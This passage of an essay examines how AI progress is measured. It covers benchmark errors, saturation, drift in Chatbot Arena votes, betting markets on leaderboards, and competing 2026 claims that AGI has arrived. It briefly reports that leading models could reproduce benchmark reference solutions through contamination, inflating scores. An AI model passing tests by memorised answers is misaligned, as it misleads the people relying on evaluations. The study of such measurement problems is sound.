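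The audit covered only problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4 per cent of them found to be flawed is not the rate for the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent. If all 82 rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best score that Epoch AI listed in November 2026 was 83 per cent. Some of the 82 are probably still solvable, so the leading model may not have reached the limit, but small differences between top scores mean very little.

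A model could beat that limit if it had memorised the expected solution. The audit found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a strong sign of contamination. A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that is not public. At its release, leading models solved about 23 per cent of it, compared with over 70 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from contamination. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no reliable general method of detecting contamination.

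Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of the problems in its own FrontierMath benchmark and published a corrected version in June 2026. The hardest part, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43. An error in an answer key especially distorts the top of a ranking, because the models good enough to find the right answer lose a point. But Epoch AI could find these errors and rescore the models. If an invented quotation fools visitors to a voting site, there is no answer key to correct, and their votes stay in the record.

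Tests also stop distinguishing between systems as scores approach the maximum, and lately this has happened very quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88 per cent for Claude Fable 5 on the corrected Tier 4, compared with less than 10 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 at the start of 2026. That comparison overstates the whole field's progress, because GPT-5.2 had already reached 32 per cent by Epoch AI's figures. Still, by November the best score was 100 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years.

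A saturated test can't reliably rank the top models. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the best score is 97 per cent, or about six wrong answers. A model at 95 per cent has about ten wrong. The margin of error on each score is more than 2 percentage points, so the four-question difference could be due to chance. If researchers correlate such a test with Arena's ratings among the top models, the correlation will be low, largely because the test can't separate those models.

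Publishers respond by replacing the tests, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 of its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50 without any model getting worse.

Replacements are getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmarks can no longer rely on text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours, and do better than AI. New tests will have to give up at least one of these features. Some can use pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each one, and the best models scored about 40 per cent. Others could give up easy grading and rely on people who already judge such work, such as the editors of a law review or the jury of a short-story contest. These would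 be formal evaluations with human judges, like the Mathematical Olympiad, and choosing the judges would avoid the main weakness of crowd votes.

### When money depends on the ranking

The betting site Polymarket has run monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model, defined as the one with the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at a stated time. Traders were therefore forecasting the result of a crowd vote, and a newspaper would have misread the odds if it quoted them as a view on whose AI was most capable.

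A contract's settlement rules can decide who gets paid. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model went to the top of Arena's default ranking, which corrects for style. But that month's contract used the ranking without the correction, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead, so it paid out on Google. A rule that used the default ranking would have been just as reasonable. For a time, the contracts also broke ties by the alphabetical order of the companies' names.

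Markets also give people a reason to interfere with the vote. On 22 November 2026, Google held the first three places on Arena's list, with Meta's Muse Wonder 15 points behind the leader. If 300 false votes can add about 20 points to a model with 5,000 genuine ones, about 225 could lift Muse Wonder by 15 points and change the winning company. Closing the 7-point gap between Carbon and Argon would take only about 100 false votes, but both models belong to Google, so the payout on a contract for the leading company would not change.

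Something irrelevant can decide a contract even if nobody cheats. Arena changes its filters and sometimes recalculates a model's score from newer votes, and either change on the last day of the month could affect who gets paid. A better contract would use the average score over a week, fix the style setting in advance, and treat the result as a draw unless the leader's margin exceeded the margin of error. Contracts on formal tests need similar care. One based on a FrontierMath score, for example, would need a rule on whether later corrections to the answers count.

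### Which question each instrument answers

Votes and tests disagree partly because they answer different questions, and a milestone claim should rest on the one that matches it.

| Question | Suitable evidence | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot's answers will the public prefer? | A vote on prompts like the public's | Whether the lead exceeds the margin of error |
| Can a system solve problems that have known answers? | A formal test | Errors in the answers, contamination, and room left at the top |
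| How does a new model compare with one from years ago? | An index such as the ECI | Which tests each model took |
| Is advice in law or medicine correct? | Specialists with time to look things up | How often the specialists agree with one another |
| Which model suits a particular company? | A trial on the company's own work | Whether the version and settings match those it will use |

Neither kind of ranking answers the last question well, but existing votes can help narrow the choice. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people set how much each type of prompt counts and see how the ranking changes. Their trial with ten practitioners is enough to show that people can use the tool, but not that it helps them choose better models. A hospital could give health questions most of the weight and ignore the 30 per cent of prompts about software. But most of the voters cannot tell whether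 a medical answer is right, so the hospital would still need its own doctors to check the top-ranked models.

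## Telling a raised standard from a corrected one

When AI systems get close to the top score on a test, researchers usually write a harder one. People who think AI has already passed enough tests call this moving the goalposts, but the phrase covers at least three different things. Judges may apply a harsher standard to the same output (evaluation drift), researchers may replace a proxy task that proved too easy, and people may change a definition because money or reputation depends on it. Replacing a bad proxy corrects a mistake, but the other two can reverse a verdict without anyone learning anything new about the system.

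### The AI effect

The complaint about raised standards is older than today's chatbots. Pamela McCorduck observed in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that once a machine solves a problem, people stop seeing the problem as evidence of intelligence, a pattern known as the AI effect. A popular version, called Tesler's theorem, is that AI is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after Deep Blue's win in 1997, and software that reads printed text went from a central research problem to an ordinary product.

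Scientific American's November 2025 article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes the complaint about current systems. A friend of the writer argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. The article also includes an explanation from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thinks people protect their sense of being special by dismissing whatever machines can do as merely mechanical.

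Some people may raise the standard out of vanity, but others may have learned something. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess well without the wider abilities of human players. We can't tell vanity from learning in the historical examples, which rarely follow the same people over time. Those who called chess a test of intelligence in 1960 may not be the ones who dismissed Deep Blue in 1997. A better study would have the same people judge the same output at different times.

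### Harsher votes on the same models

Chen and colleagues came close to this using Chatbot Arena's public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between two models whose versions do not change, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. The votes were blind, so voters could not mark a model down for being old.

The researchers looked at how often voters chose "both are bad". This share averaged 17.1 per cent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. If voters' standards and questions had stayed the same, it should have stayed about the same for any given pair of models. The calculation compares each pair only with itself, so the arrival of better or worse models on the site cannot explain the rise.

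However, few pairs lasted the whole period. About 92 per cent of the votes date from 2024, and a typical vote comes from a pair that was compared over only about two months, so the trend combines many short, overlapping records. As a simpler check, Chen and colleagues took the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. For every pair, voters rejected both answers more often in the later period, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. If each pair's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of all fourteen rising would be one in 16,384. The pairs share some models and voters, so that figure overstates the evidence against chance, but chance is still a poor explanation for the rise.

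Voters' preferences between the two models changed much less. Over seven and a half months in 2024, "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points in total. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend over the same period, and could have moved by up to about 1.9 points in either direction. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when there were few votes and the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points.

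An invented pair shows how the verdicts can become harsher while the preference stays the same.

| Out of 100 votes on one pair | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model wins | 44 | 34 |
| Weaker model wins | 22 | 17 |
| Tie | 19 | 19 |
| Both are bad | 15 | 30 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 67% | 67% |
| Rating lead, from decisive votes only | 120 points | 120 points |
| Rating lead, if ties and "both are bad" count as half a win each | 78 points | 60 points |

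Under the half-win rule, which Arena's early code used, the stronger model loses 18 points of its lead even though voters prefer it as often as before. A change in absolute standards can therefore affect a ranking meant to measure only relative strength.

Drift can also hide progress. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against an average model from May 2023. Yet over the same period, "both are bad" went from 19.4 to 20.6 per cent of all votes on the site. Anyone following only that share would have concluded that AI had not improved in 15 months.

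### Whether the voters changed

One possible explanation is that sceptics replaced early enthusiasts in the crowd. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared voters with their own earlier votes. Among the 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. A stricter comparison used only cases in which the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. The rise in those cases was 2.30 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

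A "voter" in this data is a network address, which a household or a whole office can share. Some apparent changes of mind may therefore be one person voting in March and another in May. But this would not by itself push the votes in one direction.

New voters also became harsher. When judging the same pairs of models, people who first voted in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than people who first voted in May 2023. The later group had probably used better AI elsewhere before they arrived. Voters were no harsher right after a battle that included a strong model, so if better AI does raise people's standards, it seems to do so slowly.

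The researchers tested other explanations as well. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Possible explanation | Check | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors asked harder questions | Adjust for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 points |
| | Use only easy, single-message questions in English | 1.30 points |
| | Use only prompts that recur often | 1.61 points, give or take 1.9 |
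| Companies changed how they ran the models | Use only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 points |
| Arena changed its website | Measure the trend only between one change and the next | 1.03 points |
| A surge of visitors in August 2024 distorted the result | Leave out that week | 1.56 points |

The rise remains in every check, but the check on website changes reduces it by 40 per cent and the check on answer length reduces it by 32 per cent. The check on recurring prompts comes closest to asking the same questions at different dates, but it uses relatively few votes and is the only one of the 28 versions of the estimate that is not statistically significant. The log contains no text, so nobody can confirm that the questions stayed the same.

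Chen and colleagues also estimated how much unmeasured differences between prompts would have to matter to explain the whole rise. Their main estimate is 36 times as much as the measured differences. That figure depends on assuming that prompts explain very little about how people vote. Under the loosest assumption they tried, it falls to 2.7 times, which is still a lot.

The models themselves may have changed even though their version names did not. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked kept a stable answer length. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4 got shorter by about 4 per cent a month, while those from Llama 3 70B got longer by about 6 per cent. Companies may have changed the settings, or visitors may have asked for different things, but in either case a fixed version name doesn't guarantee the same output.

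If the voters did change, the change may still have been fair. A voter who has learned to spot invented quotations is correcting an old mistake when they reject an answer they would have accepted a year earlier. Another voter may reject a good answer because newer models write better, which raises the standard. Both cast the same vote, so the study cannot separate them. Its data end in August 2024, so it also does not show whether the drift continued.

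### How to correct for drift

Frozen models can also be used to remove most of the drift. Chen and colleagues took 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. Seventeen appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise in "both are bad" was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then subtracted the change in verdicts on all the pairs that did not include it, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

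Suppose the rejection rate for a company's model rises from 15 to 24 per cent in six months, while the rate for unchanged reference models rises by 8 points. That leaves only 1 point of the 9-point rise for the company to explain. Without the reference models, its engineers might spend weeks looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

This correction removes any effect that is the same for all the models, such as that of harder questions, even if the cause is unknown. It would not remove a change that affected only one model, such as people growing tired of phrases it often uses.

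Saved pairs of questions and answers would be a stricter reference because they cannot change. With little extra work, the organisers of a milestone panel could mix the new answers with a few that an earlier panel had accepted, without telling the judges which were which. If the judges rejected the old answers, the organisers would know that the standard had moved and could ask why.

Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected figure too, because people's needs may really have grown. A law firm choosing an assistant in 2026 gains little from knowing that a model would have satisfied it in 2023.

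### When a passed test deserves a replacement

*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on AI progress, uses an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to tell fair replacements of a test from unfair ones. When astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, they proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth also changed their theory when it failed, but they added extra circles to the planets' paths that explained old observations without predicting new ones. By this standard, a critic may replace a test if the new one comes with a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

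The ARC-AGI tests do well by this standard. In 2019, François Chollet published the first set of puzzles along with a theory of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. OpenAI's o3 scored about 80 per cent on those puzzles in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025 with puzzles that required more complicated reasoning, and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with games that required exploration and planning. When the essay appeared, the ordinary models it cites scored below 1 per cent on the games. GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a near-perfect score with the Provider Adapter, which shows that a system could pass.

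A near miss can also reveal a condition that people had been applying without noticing. The essay's author asked a graduate seminar whether a chatbot could be a friend in the way a text-only online friend can. A student who had such friends realised that they all expected to meet if one of them travelled nearby, and would be hurt if a friend visited the area without telling them. The student stated this expectation only because of AI, but it had always applied to people, so it was not invented to exclude machines.

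Chen (a different Chen), Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in their *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing that a theory is dogma if it retreats after each success and always predicts failure just beyond the latest one. That is a fair charge against anyone who has watched AI pass one test after another without becoming any less sure that it lacks the ability.

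A small calculation shows how much a pass should count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has some broad ability. They expect a system with the ability to pass a test 90 per cent of the time, and one without it to pass 30 per cent of the time. After a pass, their estimate should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43 per cent. After passes on three such tests, it should reach 87 per cent, if lucky or misleading passes are independent across the tests.

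A critic who stays at 20 per cent implies that a system without the ability would have been just as likely to pass. That is sometimes true. Deep Blue played chess well by searching through moves, without any wider intelligence, and a system may score well on an exam because the answer key leaked. If one shortcut explains several passes, they count for little more than one. But the critic has to identify the shortcut. It is unfair to say after every pass that the test was only a test, without naming a result that would count, even if many of the tests deserved replacing.

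### The argument over AGI in 2026

A changed definition is harder to judge than a changed test, because nobody has the authority to define AGI. *Summits and Goalposts* cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's view that the term was more useful when AI was further away. Around 2006, it meant something clearly different from spam filters. Current systems meet some people's definitions but fall far short of others'.

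The *Nature* essay, published in February 2026 by four authors, two of them philosophers, argued that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist. Johnson, in a University of California account, describes the essay's three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and conversation good enough for a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. The essay claims that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is too demanding a requirement because few people reach it.

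Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that this conclusion depends on a weakened definition. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that high scores on fixed tests were never enough. They also object to definitions based on economically useful work and link the weakening to companies' commercial interests.

They are right that a collection of test scores can leave out reliability in new situations, but some of their evidence is weak. They use Eugene Goostman to illustrate how easy the Turing test is to game, though GPT-4.5, given a persona prompt, had by then passed a far better version of the test. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but productivity depends on how businesses use AI as well as on what it can do.

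More importantly, they tighten the definition themselves. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, which concerns only what a system does. But they then argue that behaviour is not enough, because similar answers can come from very different processes. Their best example is a study in which language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin. This overconfidence is a real fault, but it is a difference in behaviour, so a better test could detect it.

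This is awkward for Marcus, one of the three, because his ten tasks with Brundage all test what a system does. If processes matter more than behaviour, eight successes would not show general intelligence either. But under the bet, eight successes would be strong evidence, which implies that behaviour can be enough when the tasks are broad and open-ended. This second position is easier to defend because a machine could prove it wrong.

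### What the companies claimed in September

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 3 September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times.

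Brockman became vaguer after the launch, making a claim that no test of any one model could disprove. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that he announced an AGI era and let people attribute it to "this model, the last one, or the next one".

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows, and 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results don't show whether Astra outperforms people, but the tests are closer to the work the charter describes than puzzle games are.

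On 6 September Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared without qualification that AGI had arrived. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to supply many more chips. By Roytburg's count, Huang had said twice before that AGI was here. This time he left out the definition he had used in March, which involved a billion-dollar company.

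Marcus objected that Huang gave neither evidence nor a definition, and called the declaration an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". The first objection is decisive, because nobody can check a claim without knowing what would make it true. Huang's financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but neither that interest nor Marcus's bet against early AGI shows that either man is wrong.

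Definitions can also change by accident. The Next Web says that Brockman used the charter's definition and gives it as "systems generally smarter than humans", but that phrase is not in the charter's wording. The paraphrase leaves out the charter's mentions of autonomy and work, so a system that did well on written exams might meet it.

Early in the year, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, disputed the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she also thought the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". She proposed a separate milestone, a population of AI systems that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died, which would require running power plants, mines and chip factories. She thinks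 this is more likely than not within ten years and expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd, a disagreement that is easy to miss when the question is only whether AGI has arrived.

The table compares these standards with OpenAI's charter.

| Who set the standard | What it requires | Compared with the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion in profit | Easier to check, but says nothing about breadth or autonomy |
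| Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026 | Good conversation and expert-level performance in several fields | Looser, since a system need not outperform people at most work |
| Huang, March 2026 | Creating a $1 billion company | Looser, since one success is enough |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026 | Reliable competence in new situations, from the right kind of process | Tighter about how a system works, but with no figure to reach |
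| Planned Obsolescence, early 2026 | AI that can sustain itself without people | Much tighter, but under a different name |

The companies and the *Nature* essay mostly loosened the standard, and the critics mostly tightened it. The economist Basil Halperin suggests looking at real interest rates, which neither side controls. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to speed up growth greatly, these rates should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of growth. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but he attributes part of that to spending on data centres and says Astra added little. Interest rates are useful evidence of what investors expect from AI, though investors can be wrong about what it can do.

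### The panel that was supposed to verify AGI

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle whether that had happened. A 2023 agreement, revealed by a news report in December 2024, used the $100 billion profit figure instead. That figure would have been easier to apply, but a very profitable chatbot could have met it, and a highly capable system that OpenAI gave away might not have.

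In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the companies would have an independent expert panel verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The change was sensible because Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to resist. Scientific American asked how the panel would decide. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed.

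The arrangement seems to have ended two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, so it is unclear from it whether anyone had joined the panel or whether the panel had ever met. Willison infers that the clause is no longer in force, which is the most natural reading, although neither company said so directly.

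When Brockman made his claim in September, there was probably no longer a panel to check it. The change removed one strong reason to distort the definition, since the revenue payments no longer depend on whether the definition is met. It also removed the only judge both companies had agreed to accept.

### Three questions to ask about a new standard

One way to tell a raised standard from a corrected one is to check whether the new condition was written down before the result. If it was, it cannot have been chosen to exclude the system that passed. But some faults are only found later, as when Barnett looked at the MATH test and found easy problems. A condition added after the result can still be fair if the judge also applies it to earlier systems and to people.

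A condition that most people fail cannot be a requirement for human-level ability, though it may be a good test of something greater. For example, critics who say that a model makes confident mistakes should report how often people make the same mistakes on the same material.

One way to tell a raised standard from a corrected one is to check whether the old verdict still stands in the record. Deep Blue beat Kasparov regardless of what anyone now thinks chess proves, and an honest critic can acknowledge the win and then explain why it meant less than people expected. Someone who denies that the old milestone was ever met should point to the wording in its criteria that the system failed to satisfy.

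| Change | Written before the result? | Would people meet it? | Does the old verdict stand? | Likely description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 follows ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | Yes, human testers could solve nearly all the games | Yes | Corrected proxy |
| Chess stops counting as a sign of general intelligence | Mostly not | Yes, chess players can do many other things | Yes | Corrected proxy, but late |
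| Arena voters reject the same models more often | No, voters never wrote their standards down | Unknown, since the votes compared only AI answers | Yes, every vote has a date | Drift, part of which may be correction |
| Critics ask for the right kind of process | As an argument, yes; as a test, no | Unknown until someone writes the test | Yes, they accept the scores | Raised standard, unless a test follows |
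| Huang stops mentioning the billion-dollar company | No new condition | Not applicable | Unclear | Abandoned standard |

A standard can also be too high without anyone having raised it. Marcus and Brundage published their ten tasks in December 2024, long before Astra, so Marcus did not invent them to keep Astra from counting as AGI. Someone who thinks the tasks are too demanding a test for AGI can say so without accusing him of raising the standard.
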